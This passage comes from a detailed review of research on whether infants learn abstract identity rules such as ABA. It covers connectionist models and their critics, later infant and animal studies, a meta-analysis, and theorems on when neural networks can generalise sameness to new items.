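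That objection is right, and the distance formula shows why the change mattered. The consonants of "wo" and "fe" are 3 apart on the sonority scale, but those of "vo" and "fe" are only 1 apart. For a network trained on ABA, "vo fe fe" is therefore much closer to an acceptable sentence than "wo fe fe" was, though the change would make no difference to a learner with an identity rule.

According to the reply, the networks also passed even Vilcu and Hadley's unbalanced version, with 20 networks for each training pattern. The two groups got opposite results from what should have been the same simulation. Vilcu and Hadley gave no significance tests, and their differences on this test were small, so the reply's result is somewhat more convincing.

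The groups again disagreed about numbers outside the scale. The reply found that the gap between inconsistent and consistent sentences grew as the test values moved further out, up to 4 points beyond the training range. But the two test syllables also moved further apart. Their consonants differed by 4 and their vowels by 1 at the smallest distance from the range, and by 13 and 10 at the largest. The syllables in Vilcu and Hadley's example were (−10, 8) and (−9, 8), which differ by 1 in the consonant and not at all in the vowel. A network that responds to the distance between the syllables would do well on the first test and badly on the second, so the results may not conflict.

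Shultz and colleagues called such values "somewhat irrelevant" to psychology, because no human speech sound corresponds to them. This is a fair defence of the network as a model of infants, but a less convincing one of its ability to generalise, which Shultz and Bale had claimed extended beyond the training range.

In their last test, Vilcu and Hadley trained networks only on ABA sentences with a low-high-low contour, such as 1 2 1 and 3 6 3. On new ABA sentences with that contour, such as 6 7 6, the error was 1.21, compared with 3.29 for ABB sentences. But on ABA sentences with a high-low-high contour, such as 7 6 7, the error was 4.55, higher than for the untrained ABB pattern. The reply was that the infants' sentences had no such bias. On the sonority scale, half of the ABA training sentences in the first experiment rise and then fall, and the other half fall and then rise, so the infants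 could not have relied on contour alone.

Both points are correct. The original networks must have learned something about repetition, because the contours cancelled out. But when repetition and contour were both present, the networks followed contour, and nothing in their design gives repetition priority. Nobody has given infants the same biased training, so it is not known whether they would do better.

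Shultz and Bale published the final reply in this exchange, *Neural networks discover a near-identity relation to distinguish simple syntactic forms*, in 2006. They wrote that the networks learn a "near-identity" relation, meaning that they detect that the duplicated words are nearly identical and use this to tell the patterns apart. That description seems accurate, and it concedes part of the criticism. Near-identity comes in degrees and depends on how the words are encoded, whereas the first and third syllables of an ABA sentence either match or do not.

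Vilcu and Hadley also re-tested Altmann and Dienes's network, which keeps learning during the test. After ABA training, its error was 0.84 on ABA sentences and 0.85 on ABB. After ABB training, it was 0.85 on ABA and 0.87 on ABB. The error was slightly higher on ABB sentences whichever pattern the network had learned, and other settings did not help. But Marcus, although also a critic of the model, had done some pilot testing and believed that the original effect was robust, so the model's status is unclear.

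### Marcus's reply to the models

Marcus (2001), in *The Algebraic Mind*, the book that includes the chapter with the 1010 copying task, set out to change the terms of the argument. He dropped the labels "eliminative" and "implementational" connectionism. People tended to put "mere" in front of the second, although finding out how the brain carries out rules would be an enormous advance, and few researchers described themselves as eliminative connectionists anyway. He also broke the idea that the mind manipulates symbols into three claims that could stand or fall separately:

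1. The mind represents abstract relations between variables.
2. It builds structures inside structures, so that "the book that is on the table" differs from "the table that is on the book".
3. It distinguishes individuals, such as Felix, from kinds, such as cats.

The experiments with syllables bear only on the first.

Marcus compared variables to buckets. Storing the value 0.5 in a variable x is like filling bucket x halfway, and copying x into y is like pouring bucket x into bucket y. If a variable needs several buckets, such as one each for quarters, dimes, nickels and pennies, copying still works as long as the same operation is applied to every bucket. A network with one unit per variable is like the single bucket, and training can only choose among functions that treat all numbers the same way, such as copying or doubling. With several units per variable, ordinary training does not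 ensure that the same operation is applied to each unit.

By this time Marcus knew of at least nine models of the infant results, all of which had appeared within a year of the experiments. He sorted most of them by whether they had an operation that applies to every instance of a variable. In his table, the models with such an operation generalise to new items and the others do not. Dominey and Ramus's two networks fall into different groups, as do Shultz's network and the plain simple recurrent network. He concluded that the remaining question was how the mind performs operations over variables, not whether it does.

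Marcus himself suggested registers, memory elements that hold a value until something overwrites it. A single unit that feeds back into itself can work as a register. With the right weight, an input of 1 switches it on, an input of 0 switches it off, and an input of 0.5 leaves it as it was. To show that people need some memory of this kind, he borrowed an example from Jackendoff and Mataric. Someone who usually parks in lot L but used lot E this morning can remember the exception after one occurrence, despite years of habit. Marcus supposed that the brain also has a stock of basic instructions, such as "copy" and "compare", which work on whatever a register contains. He called this a hunch and had no direct evidence for it, nor could he explain how an infant would combine the instructions into a rule after hearing a few examples.

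### When does a network contain a variable?

Dominey and Ramus's second network is the easiest case, because it keeps syllables in separate places and has a device that compares what those places contain. Alhama and Zuidema, who are often critical of Marcus, agree that this adds a form of variable. Shastri and Chang's network is also uncontroversial, since they designed it to bind syllables to positions.

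Shultz's network is much harder to classify. Marcus argued that each input unit is a variable ("first word", "second word" or "third word") and that the unit's activation is the variable's current value. He drew a simplified version with weights that copy the first and third words, and said it was easy to see how the real network could work this way. But he acknowledged that Shultz had not published the weights, so the drawing shows only what such a network could do. According to Alhama and Zuidema, Vilcu and Hadley's further analysis found that the network does not perform this mapping. Marcus himself had written that each network needs to be investigated before anyone decides whether it implements symbols, but he did not do that here.

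Shultz had anticipated the charge. In his view, a real variable keeps its value available for later steps, whereas in his network the values disappear into a mixture as soon as they reach the S-shaped hidden units. Shultz and Bale called Marcus's similar reading of Negishi's network "a highly idiosyncratic interpretation of variable binding". Requiring a variable's value to remain available is reasonable, because a stored value seems useless if nothing can retrieve it. But "disappear" is too strong for an autoencoder. The output units recover each syllable to within the permitted error, so the hidden units must still contain the information in some form.

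Marcus's definition is a better test than either the drawing or the hidden units. He wrote that an operation over variables works the same way whether the item is familiar or unfamiliar. By that definition, Shultz's network does not have a true algebraic rule, because its errors rose roughly tenfold when the inputs left the training range, and how strongly it reacts to a broken pattern depends on which syllables break it. It still told the infants' patterns apart, which is a problem for the claim that only a system with such a rule could do so.

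Marcus can fairly reply that much of the network's success came from its design. Shultz gave the network three labelled positions, presented all three syllables at once, and represented each syllable as a number, so that identical syllables had a difference of 0. Elman's network had none of these advantages. But they fall well short of a rule, and Shultz's network still had to learn which two positions held the same syllable.

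Gasser and Colunga's sameness units raise the opposite difficulty. Marcus compared them to a microprocessor instruction that calculates the similarity of any two numbers without experience. Gasser and Colunga denied that their model was symbolic, because a symbolic variable works the same way whatever it contains, while their units are sensitive to how alike two syllables are. Alhama and Zuidema accept that the network has no symbolic variables but argue that it does have rules, because the relations are present before training begins. All of them agree that the network did not learn the comparison but was given it by its designers, and this is the most important point for the infants.

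Marcus found variables in single units, in registers and in the timing of activity, and he found the rule in the teacher outside Seidenberg and Elman's network. "Variable" could come to mean whatever a successful model contains, though his definition does exclude some things. A table that lists 1 as Adam and 2 as Eve has no rule, however useful it is, and neither does a network that has learned each item separately. He also insisted that the symbolic view had become falsifiable, because there were now genuine alternatives to compare it with.

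Marcus wrote that Altmann and Dienes's network, which he classed as having no operation over variables, offered "a bona fide alternative account" of the original infant data. That makes the network a counterexample to his argument. Yet his table lists it as a failure, because it did not pass his later test with "fe wo wo" and so had not learned a relation that holds for any item.

This changes the standard from matching the infants to generalising freely. If success means applying a relation to any item, it is almost true by definition that successful models have an operation that applies to every item. The evidence was thin even by that standard. He credited five models with such an operation, but gave only Dominey and Ramus's a plain "yes" for generalising to new items, and gave the other four a "probably yes".

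The book also restates the 1998 argument about training independence, which follows from the equations and so does not have this weakness. The argument that variables are a general requirement is therefore much weaker than the argument against one popular way of learning.

The connectionists Shultz and Bale also argued more broadly that rules are a convenient high-level description of what the units and weights do, and that the best model covers most of the data with the fewest special assumptions. Their own model needed no hand-wired comparisons, outside teacher or earlier training. Marcus answered that parsimony is hard to measure, since a network with thousands of weights arguably has thousands of free parameters. He added that it is useful only for choosing between models that already fit the facts.

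Shultz also fairly challenged Marcus and colleagues in return for proposing that infants extract rules without building a working model to show how this would produce a gradual loss of attention, differences between infants or the occasional reversal. Alhama and Zuidema know of only two symbolic models of the experiment in the following twenty years. They suggest that modellers showed little interest because the task is almost trivial once they assume rules and variables.

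The two accounts make different predictions. If infants have learned a rule about identity, they should treat a pattern as broken whenever they can hear a difference between the two syllables, however small. If they have learned near-identity, they should look longer when the syllables are less similar. Shultz and Bale drew attention to this kind of contrast in 2000. Researchers would have learned more from an experiment that varied the similarity of the test syllables than from further argument over definitions.

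### Scoring the models

The disagreement continued partly because modellers never agreed on what a model had to do. Alhama and Zuidema reviewed these networks in 2019 and found that each team had chosen its own measure to stand in for infants' looking time.

| Model | What the modellers measured |
|---|---|
| Negishi | Error in predicting the next syllable |
| Christiansen and Curtin | Success at finding the boundaries between words |
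| Seidenberg and Elman | Activity of a unit trained to label the two patterns |
| Altmann and Dienes | Closeness of the prediction to the actual syllable, after practice on the test sentence |
| Shultz | Error in reproducing the whole sentence |
| Sirois and colleagues | Number of presentations needed to absorb the sentence |
| Shastri and Chang | Error in the units for position |
| Gasser and Colunga | Activity of the units for sameness and difference |
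| Dominey and Ramus | Time before the correct output unit responds |

These numbers have no common scale, so nobody can say which model fits the infants best. One network's errors of 14.5 and 8.2 cannot be compared with another's figures of 80% and 75%, and neither pair can be converted into seconds of looking. The choice of measure can also determine whether a model is judged successful, as it did when Marcus scored Altmann and Dienes's network by its most active unit.

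Alhama and Zuidema's more serious criticism is that most of the measures show only whether a model reacts differently to two patterns, not whether it has learned that the first syllable equals the third. The exceptions among the networks are Shastri and Chang's and Gasser and Colunga's, where the measured units represent the relation itself, but the designers had built most of that relation into these networks. For the other networks, a small average difference between responses to the two patterns was enough to count as success, and Shultz's network shows how a model can produce such a difference in a way that fails with other sounds.

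They propose scoring every model separately on telling the patterns apart and on completing a new sequence correctly. They also want models that learn from brief exposure. The infants heard each sentence three times, whereas most of the networks went through the training sentences many times.

Infants have been tested only on telling the patterns apart, not on completing them. According to *Pattern Learning in Infants and Neural Networks*, more than one description of a regularity will normally fit people's responses. A network that separates the patterns but cannot complete "wo fe ..." might therefore be either a poor model of a seven-month-old or a very good one. Alhama and Zuidema know of no experimental procedure that could reveal exactly what the infants had learned.

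## Later infant studies and the question of which rule is learned, 2000 to 2019

Researchers can test which rule an infant has learned by choosing training sentences that fit two rules and seeing which one the infant applies to new syllables. Gerken (2005) did this with nine-month-olds in *Decisions, decisions*. Each infant heard four of the 16 AAB sentences from Marcus's third experiment, or ABA versions of them such as "le di le". For some infants the B syllable varied, so the sentences had little in common except their pattern. For others it was always "di", so those who heard AAB sentences could learn either that pattern or simply that "di" comes last.

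| Training sentences (AAB version) | AAB test sentences | ABA test sentences | Consistent (seconds) | Inconsistent (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| le le di, wi wi je, ji ji li, de de we | ko ko ba, po po ga | ba ko ba, ga po ga | 13.51 | 10.14 |
| le le di, wi wi di, ji ji di, de de di | ko ko ba, po po ga | ba ko ba, ga po ga | 10.74 | 10.18 |
| le le di, wi wi di, ji ji di, de de di | ko ko di, po po di | ko di ko, po di po | 9.33 | 6.25 |

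Each row comes from a separate group of 16 infants. Infants who had heard varied syllables could tell the patterns apart in new syllables. Those whose sentences had all contained "di" could do so only when the test sentences also contained "di". Gerken concluded that these infants had learned where "di" goes rather than the broader pattern.

This would mean that infants don't automatically extract the most abstract rule available. But the evidence is weak. Although the effect in the first row is significant and the one in the second is not, the difference between them is not significant (p = 0.11). The infants also listened longer to the consistent sentences, whereas Marcus's infants listened longer to the inconsistent ones. Gerken suggested that the shorter test, the smaller training set or the similarity of the test sentences might explain the reversal.

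According to a footnote, Gerken first tried the original comparison, AAB against ABB with all 16 sentences, on seven-month-olds, but they showed only a marginal preference for ABB overall. Gerken therefore switched to AAB against ABA, and to nine-month-olds because their data were more robust. Further pilot tests showed no effect with more than four test trials, so the published experiments used four. Such choices are normal in infant research, but they make it easier to get a significant result by chance.

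### Counting what a rule allows

Gerken's question also applies to the 1999 experiments, because "any three syllables" fits an ABA training set just as well as ABA does. In 2011 Michael Frank and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed an explanation for why a learner would choose ABA. Their model is Bayesian, which means that it gives each candidate rule a probability and revises it as examples arrive. It relies on the size principle, under which each example has a probability of one divided by the number of strings the rule allows. For a rule $h$ that allows $|h|$ strings and fits all $n$ examples,

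$$P(h \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(h)\left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

where $P(h)$ is the rule's probability before any examples. A rule that fails to fit even one example drops to 0.

Suppose a language has eight syllables. There are 8 × 7 = 56 ABA strings in which A and B differ, and 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 strings of any kind. If a rule allowing only ABA strings and a rule allowing any string start out equally probable, one ABA example makes the first rule 512/56, or about 9, times as probable as the second. After three different examples the ratio is about 9.14³, or 764, because if any string were allowed, three random ones would all be ABA only about once in 764 attempts. This assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the strings the rule allows. Tenenbaum had earlier taken a similar approach, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, to how people learn a category from a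 few positive examples.

The same arithmetic fits Gerken's results. With the five syllables in the "di" training set, AAB allows 20 strings and "AA di" allows 4. Each example is therefore 5 times as likely under the narrower rule, and four examples together are 625 times as likely. When the last syllable varies, a single string such as "wi wi je" rules out "AA di" and leaves AAB.

Frank and Tenenbaum built the comparison for sameness into their model, so it does not explain how a learner recognises sameness. Alhama and Zuidema class it as a symbolic model, the only one in their overview. But unlike Marcus's proposal, it gives a reason to settle on one rule after a few examples.

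### Specific rules or noticeable ones

Endress (2013), in *Bayesian learning and the psychology of rule induction*, argued that people learn the rules they notice most easily, which are not always the most specific ones. In one experiment, adults listened to ABB sentences made of spoken syllables. They then heard two new items, an AAB sentence in speech and an ABB sequence of rhesus monkey calls, and chose which was more like the earlier sentences. Of the triplets that can be made from the experiment's 12 sounds, 1,000 consist entirely of speech but only 132 follow the ABB pattern. The size principle therefore favours ABB as the more specific rule, yet most people chose the speech. A control experiment showed that people could hear the repetitions in monkey calls.

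Frank (2013) replied in *Throwing out the Bayesian baby with the optimal bathwater* that this shows only that specificity is not the sole influence. Monkey calls are startling in what seems to be a language task, and a Bayesian model can include how noticeable a rule is as well as how specific. Frank also cited independent evidence from word learning. People who hear a new word for three Dalmatians tend to take it to mean "Dalmatian" rather than "dog", but they are less sure after a single example.

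Frank is right that the monkey experiment doesn't refute the size principle. But it does show that specificity, the original model's only basis for choosing between rules, can't by itself predict which rule people will choose. Schonberg, Marcus and Johnson's table of studies in *The roles of item repetition and position in infants’ abstract rule learning* includes similar evidence from infants. In one of these studies, Gerken and colleagues trained nine-month-olds on a single sentence. Infants who heard "le le di" recognised AAB in new syllables, but those who heard "le le zhi" did so only if the new sentences also contained "zhi". The two endings allow equally many strings, so the difference probably comes from how odd "zhi" sounds to an English-learning infant.

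Endress also doubted that infants could do the counting. In one experiment that Frank and Tenenbaum modelled, infants saw shapes and heard syllables together, which makes 262,144 possible triplets. Checking them all in five minutes would mean about 900 a second. Frank replied that the model describes the problem a learner faces, not the learner's mental steps, and that infants can judge the size of a set without counting it. The first point is fair, but the second is less convincing, because judging how many things are in view is different from judging how many unheard sentences a rule would allow.

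Two further objections had mixed success. Endress thought the model would learn a rising tune no more easily than one that goes low, high, middle, since equally many rules fit both, whereas people find the rising tune easy. When Frank ran the model, it also learned the rising tune easily, because a falling tune breaks nearly all of the rules that fit a rising one. The other objection was that a single exception makes the model reject a rule, even after 10,000 examples that fit it. Gerken had found that infants do respond to a few exceptions. Infants could again tell AAB from ABA when the "di" training ended with five extra sentences, three of which followed the pattern without "di". But three exceptions among a few sentences are very different from one in 10,000, and Frank accepted that the model oversimplifies how repeated examples affect memory.

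### Repetitions and edges

Endress proposes that people have a few simple perceptual abilities and that rule-learning experiments mostly measure these. One is a repetition detector, which presumably works best when the matching items are next to each other, less well with one item between them, and perhaps not at all across longer gaps. Another is a sensitivity to the beginning and end of a sequence. Together they are enough to detect all three patterns in the 1999 experiments. ABB has a repetition at the end, AAB has one at the beginning, and ABA has matching items at the beginning and end.

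In one of the experiments behind this idea, Endress, Scholl and Mehler gave adults seven-syllable sequences. With new syllables, the adults could recognise the pattern ABCDEFF, which has the repetition at the edge, but not ABCDDEF, which has it in the middle. They could still tell the two kinds of sequence apart in the original syllables, so they had heard the repetition in the middle without generalising it. A rule over variables would apply equally well in either place. In another experiment, with piano tones, people easily learned ABB and ABA but remained close to chance on the patterns low-high-middle and middle-high-low, even after hundreds of trials with feedback. These two patterns are also relations between variables, and are formally no more complicated than ABB and ABA.

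Schonberg and colleagues looked for the same limits in infants, using sequences of four items. Some infants saw sequences with a repetition in any position (AABC, ABBC or ABCC), and others saw sequences with the repetition always in the middle (ABBC). Both groups then saw new items that either followed the pattern or came in random order. Across the two conditions, the 40 infants aged 11 months failed to generalise and the 40 aged 14 months succeeded. Another 20 infants aged 11 months learned which particular items came at the edges of sequences like those in the second condition, so the younger infants' trouble was with the abstract repetition rather than with learning from the sequences at all.

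Some of this ability seems to be present at birth. Gervain and colleagues used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in newborns' brains while the newborns listened to syllables. In a study of 44 newborns, brain responses to ABB sequences differed from responses to sequences of three different syllables, but responses to ABA sequences did not. A later study of 66 newborns found that responses to AAB and ABB also differed from each other. These results support Pinker's view that the ability is "there from the start" better than the 1999 experiments do, though only for neighbouring repetitions. They also fit McClelland and Plaut's suggestion that the perceptual system simply registers whether a sound matches the ones around it.

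Endress explained Gerken's results differently, proposing that infants hear a sentence as wrong if it breaks *any* regularity they have picked up. After the "di" training, "ko ko ba" and "ba ko ba" are both wrong because neither contains "di", so the infants might have learned AAB without showing it. Frank objected that this depends on which regularities one assumes infants pick up. In the varied training set, for example, every AAB sentence ended in "di", "je", "li" or "we". None of the test sentences did, so by the same reasoning those infants should have failed too. This is a serious gap in the explanation, although Endress treats which regularities are easy to notice as a question for experiments. Comparing "ko ko di" with "ko po di" after the "di" training would help, because only an infant who had learned something about repetition could tell them apart.

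A repetition detector also creates a practical problem, because infants may react to repetition without having learned anything in the laboratory. *Simple rule learning is not simple* (Geambasu, 2018) describes three experiments, the last a close repeat of the original design, that failed to find rule learning. The infants instead consistently preferred sequences with neighbouring repetitions. Gerken's seven-month-olds had shown a weaker preference of this kind, for ABB. A balanced design like that of 1999 cancels out such preferences, but they still add noise and can mislead when a study tests only one direction.

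Endress credits Marcus with a similar approach in 2008, so the two sides disagreed less than before. But if Endress is right, infants' success with "ga ti ga" is very little evidence of whether they can learn other algebraic rules.

### Sounds, pictures and other species

In 1999 Marcus had suspected that the ability was not specific to language. The follow-up that he, Fernandes and Johnson published in 2007 suggested the opposite. Infants of seven and a half months learned patterns from syllables but not from tones, the timbres of instruments or animal sounds. If they trained on syllables first, however, they could recognise the pattern in the other sounds. Later studies complicated the picture:

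| What infants saw or heard | Age in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tones or chords | 4 | Learned AAB and ABA |
| Tones, after a video in which people used tones to communicate | 7 | Learned |
| Pictures of dogs or cats, side by side | 7 | Learned ABA, ABB and AAB |
| Coloured shapes, one at a time | 8 | Learned ABB when the alternative was ABA, but nothing else |
| Coloured shapes, one at a time | 11 | Learned AAB and ABB, but not ABA |
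| Human actions, one at a time | 9 | Learned ABA |

The dog study by Saffran and colleagues and the shape study by Johnson and colleagues seem to conflict. Lu and Mintz (2021), in *Learning non-adjacent rules and non-adjacent dependencies*, point out two differences that could explain this. Dogs are familiar, and the three dog pictures stayed on the screen together for nearly a second, so an infant could look back and forth between them. The shapes appeared one at a time, and the infant had to remember the first until the third appeared. In Lu and Mintz's experiment, nine-month-olds learned the ABA pattern from sequences of human actions, which also appeared one at a time. Memory for the items may therefore matter more than whether they are speech.

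Frank and Tenenbaum also used memory to explain the advantage for speech. In their simulation, infants forgot or misheard 80% of the non-speech items during training but only 10% of the syllables. Endress objected that infants would then need perfect memory for the same tones at test, because infants trained on syllables did about as well when tested on tones (an effect size of 0.75) as on new syllables (0.89). Frank answered that remembering many items throughout training is harder than judging one as it plays. This is plausible, but nobody had measured how much infants forget, and Frank and Tenenbaum chose the percentages themselves.

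Animals can also detect sameness. In 2001 Giurfa and colleagues reported that honeybees could learn to choose whichever stimulus matched a sample, and could transfer this rule from one sense to another. Geambasu describes a study by Spierings and ten Cate in which zebra finches recognised a pattern only in new combinations of familiar sounds, while budgerigars recognised it in entirely new sounds. These animals learned through rewards, so the results don't show what animals can learn from two minutes of listening, but they suggest that identity rules require neither language nor a large brain. In 2010 *Cognition* retracted the study closest to the infant experiments, a 2002 paper by Hauser, Weiss and Marcus on cotton-top tamarins, after a Harvard investigation found that the data did not support the results. Federal investigators later found that half the data in its graph were fabricated.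 They attributed the misconduct to Hauser, not to his co-authors.

### Adding the studies together

By 2017 there were enough infant experiments to combine. In *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams (2019) collected 20 reports covering 63 experiments and 1,318 infants. To compare studies with different procedures, they divided the difference in looking time between the new and familiar patterns by the spread of looking times. A positive number means infants looked longer at the new pattern. The average was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.40).

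An effect this small is hard to detect with the usual sample. If infants' looking times for the two patterns have a correlation of 0.5, an experiment with 16 infants and a true effect of 0.25 will reach significance only about 15% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 128 infants. All three of the 1999 experiments succeeded with 16 infants each, which would be surprising unless their effect was much larger than the average.

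It may have been larger, because the studies' results varied far more than chance would allow. Q, the standard measure of this variation, was 302, when it should have been about 94 for a data set of this size if every study were measuring the same effect. Some of the variation was explained by the type of stimulus. Speech had an estimated advantage of 0.20, and "meaningful" stimuli had one of 0.22. The meaningful category included syllables, faces, dogs, and tones that infants had seen people use to communicate. Once Rabagliati and colleagues had taken meaningfulness into account, speech had no significant further effect. They concluded that infants learn patterns best from things that matter to them.

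That fits the results for dogs and human actions, but the category is loose, and the researchers already knew the earlier results when they defined it. Their own experiment gives it limited support. They showed 63 infants sequences of hand gestures, and a third of the infants first watched a video in which people used such gestures to communicate. Only that third looked significantly longer at the new pattern, but the three groups did not differ significantly overall.

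The analysis also tested the repetition-detector account. If neighbouring repetitions are easier to detect, AAB and ABB should produce larger effects than ABA. The estimated difference was only 0.06 and not significant, which counts against a simple version of the account. But effects were 0.28 larger for ABB than for AAB, so a repetition at the end seems to help.

To check for publication bias, Rabagliati and colleagues looked at the 36 significant p-values. These clustered near 0, whereas they would have been spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 if there were no real effect and journals had published only the results that were significant by chance. The researchers concluded that publication bias could not explain the main finding. But the ten significant results with meaningless stimuli, such as shapes and plain tones, did not clearly show this clustering, and they thought publication bias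 was probably part of the reason.

The p-values from the eight experiments in which infants preferred the familiar pattern gave no evidence of a real effect, while those from the 28 in which infants preferred the new pattern gave strong evidence of one. Gerken's two significant results (p = 0.03 and p = 0.04) are both familiarity preferences, and they are the main evidence that infants choose the narrower rule. The debate between Frank and Endress was therefore partly about how to explain a result that may not be real.

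The p-value test can show that the significant results are not *all* flukes, but it does not show how many failed experiments went unpublished or correct the average for them. The true effect could therefore be well below 0.25, and the two large replications that came later found no effect. At least one failure is known to be missing from the average. Gerken also tested seven-month-olds on the original comparison, as the footnote reports, but the analysis includes only the 48 nine-month-olds from the paper's three published groups.

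## A proof of the limit and new tests of ordinary networks, 2016 to 2022

Marcus's argument about networks used terms such as "training space" without strictly defining them, so the two sides could disagree about whether it covered each newly proposed network. In 2016 two researchers turned part of the argument into a theorem. Over the next six years, others found ordinary kinds of network that could learn to recognise sameness in new items.

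Tupper and Shahriari (2016), in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, used a very simple identity rule. A learner sees two-letter words rated good (AA, CC and HH) or bad (GA, EH and MG). None of these words contains Y or Z. The learner must then rate YY and YZ. Tupper and Shahriari expected people to accept YY and reject YZ, though they did not know whether anyone had run exactly this experiment.

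### The theorem

Let $D$ be the training data, and let $L(D, w)$ be the rating that a learner gives to the word $w$ after training on $D$. Now define a swap $s$ that exchanges Y and Z in the second position and leaves everything else alone. It turns YY into YZ and AZ into AY, but CA stays CA. The theorem has two conditions:

1. The swap leaves the training data unchanged, so $s(D) = D$. This is true here because no training word has Y or Z in second position.
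2. The swap makes no difference to the learner. If someone swaps the letters in both the training words and the test word, the rating stays the same, so $L(s(D), s(w)) = L(D, w)$.

The proof takes one line:

$$L(D, w) = L(s(D), s(w)) = L(D, s(w))$$

The first equality holds because the swap makes no difference to the learner, and the second because the swap leaves the data unchanged. If $w$ is YY, then $s(w)$ is YZ, and the learner must give both words the same rating, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

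The proof is not specific to networks. It also holds when Y appears in the first position during training, so a learner that has seen YA, YB and YC a thousand times, all rated bad, must still treat YY and YZ alike.

The theorem also helps explain the failure. This kind of learner treats Y in first position and Y in second position as unrelated inputs. A person who did not know that they were the same letter would have no reason to prefer YY either.

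### Which networks the theorem covers

The proof is short because it leaves out the hard part, which is showing that the swap makes no difference to a real learner. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper showed this for several kinds of network in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*.

With a one-hot code, a word activates two of 52 input units, one of the first 26 for its first letter and one of the last 26 for its second. The swap exchanges units 51 and 52. To see why an ordinary network is indifferent to this, imagine a pair of twins:

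1. One network starts with random weights. Its twin has the same weights, except that those leaving unit 51 and those leaving unit 52 have changed places.
2. The twin responds to every swapped word exactly as the original responds to the unswapped one. The input $w$ affects the network only through the weighted sums $Cw$, where $C$ is the table of weights leaving the input units. If the matrix $T$ exchanges the two units, then $(CT)(Tw) = Cw$, because exchanging them twice restores the original order.
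3. The original trains on $D$ and the twin on $s(D)$. Gradient descent makes matching changes to both, so they remain twins.
4. The same random process generates every starting weight, so the twin is exactly as likely to occur as the original.

In this task $s(D)$ and $D$ are identical, so the twins have had the same training. If one rates YY at 0.7 and YZ at 0.2, the other rates YY at 0.2 and YZ at 0.7, and a modeller is equally likely to get either. Individual networks can therefore succeed by luck, but the average ratings of YY and YZ are equal.

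Marcus had reached the same conclusion about one-hot codes in 1998, by pointing out that training never changes the weights from an inactive unit. The theorem also covers codes in which every unit is active. Suppose each letter is a list of 26 numbers, and the lists for any two letters are at right angles, so that multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results gives 0. Gradient descent changes a hidden unit's incoming weights only by adding or subtracting multiples of the training inputs. If the list for Y is at right angles to all the training inputs, none of those changes affects the unit's response to Y. Generalization to a new item therefore depends on whether training covers the direction in which the item lies, and sharing units with the training items is not enough.

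This version requires plain gradient descent and starting weights that favour no direction, such as those drawn from the usual normal distribution. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so with Adam the proof covers one-hot codes but not right-angled codes in general.

The paper also gives a version of the theorem for recurrent networks, but that version does not hold as stated. A recurrent network uses the same weights for the first and second letters, so Y produces the same internal pattern in both positions, even if those weights are still random. A learner that rates a word by the squared distance between the patterns for its two letters meets all the theorem's conditions, yet it gives YY a score of 0 and YZ a score above 0 without having trained on either letter. The error is in the last step of the proof, which swaps Y and Z in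 one position, although the symmetry it relies on holds only if they are swapped in both. Recurrent networks did fail at the task in the paper's experiments, but the theorem does not prove that they must.

*Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning* (2023) applied the theorem to networks that process items joined by links. Brugiapaglia and colleagues listed transformers, the design behind modern language models, as an open question.

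### Codes that escape it

Tupper and Shahriari tested the prediction on networks with one, two and three hidden layers. They trained each network on the 24 doubles from AA to XX and on 48 random words with mismatched letters, and repeated the experiment 40 times. With a one-hot code and one hidden layer, the average rating was near 1 for AA but only about 0.3 for YY and ZZ. Mismatched words containing Y or Z scored between about 0.3 and 0.5, so the networks did not tend to rate YY and ZZ higher, and networks with more layers did no better.

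Together, the two papers tried four codes on feedforward networks, which receive both letters at once:

| Code for each letter | Does the theorem apply? | Average ratings of new words |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | Yes | No clear difference between YY and YZ |
| Random patterns at right angles to one another | Yes | No clear difference between YY and YZ |
| Random on–off patterns over 26 units | No | Above 0.5 for both YY and YZ |
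| Exactly three of 26 units on | No | Higher for YY than for YZ |

The three-unit code works better because different letters share units. Suppose the code for Y is units 4, 9 and 17, and the code for C also includes unit 4. When the network learns that CC is good, it can learn that unit 4 in the first half goes with unit 4 in the second half, which counts in favour of YY. The theorem no longer applies, because training on CC affects the response to Y more than the response to Z, and a twin with Y and Z exchanged would have had different training.

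The random on–off patterns also overlap, so overlap alone isn't enough. Two different letters in those codes typically have six or seven active units in common, so a shared unit is weak evidence that the letters match. In the three-unit code, two different letters share only about 0.35 units on average. This may explain the difference in results, although the two teams also used different training methods.

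Even with the three-unit code, the networks did not come close to rating YY at 1 and YZ at 0, and the advantage for YY was much weaker in recurrent networks. Brugiapaglia and colleagues left readers to decide whether this result was an exception to Marcus's claim. It is at least compatible with Marcus's account, because a new letter in this code usually lies inside the training space.

In another experiment, they used a code that a network had learned. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits. For each image, it produced ten numbers, its estimated probabilities that the digit was 0, 1, 2 and so on. They then trained a second network to judge, from these numbers, whether two images showed the same digit. It trained on 2,400 pairs of digits from 0 to 7, and the test also included 8 and 9.

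The second network did better on the new digits when the first had gone through its training images once rather than 12 times. The extra training made the first network better at recognising individual digits but made the relation between them harder for the second to learn. A well-trained recogniser puts nearly all the probability on one digit, so its output is almost a one-hot code and has little of the overlap between digits that a poorly trained one creates by spreading the probability around.

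### Equality between random vectors

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) developed a more successful set of networks. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, they asked whether a network could learn from examples to compare items for sameness. Michael Frank, a member of the team, had built that comparison into his earlier Bayesian model.

They represented each object as a vector, a list of ten random numbers. The network received two vectors at a time, had one hidden layer of 100 units, and learned to label the pair "same" or "different". Half of the pairs consisted of two identical vectors. No pair appeared twice, and the test used vectors that had not occurred in training. The network performed above chance almost immediately and was nearly perfect after 1,000 or more examples. Some of the networks used vectors that an earlier task had adjusted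 to carry information about properties, comparable to "blue" or "four-sided". Those networks learned faster, but networks without the adjustment also succeeded.

Weights that solve the task exactly are easy to write down. For each entry $i$ of the vectors $a$ and $b$, one hidden unit computes $a_i - b_i$ and another computes $b_i - a_i$, and each is set to 0 if its result is negative. Adding up all the hidden units gives

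$$\sum_i |a_i - b_i|$$

which is 0 if the vectors are identical and positive otherwise. Nothing in this sum depends on which vectors they are. Geiger and colleagues presented it as proof that a solution exists, and used the experiment to find out whether training could reach one that works as well.

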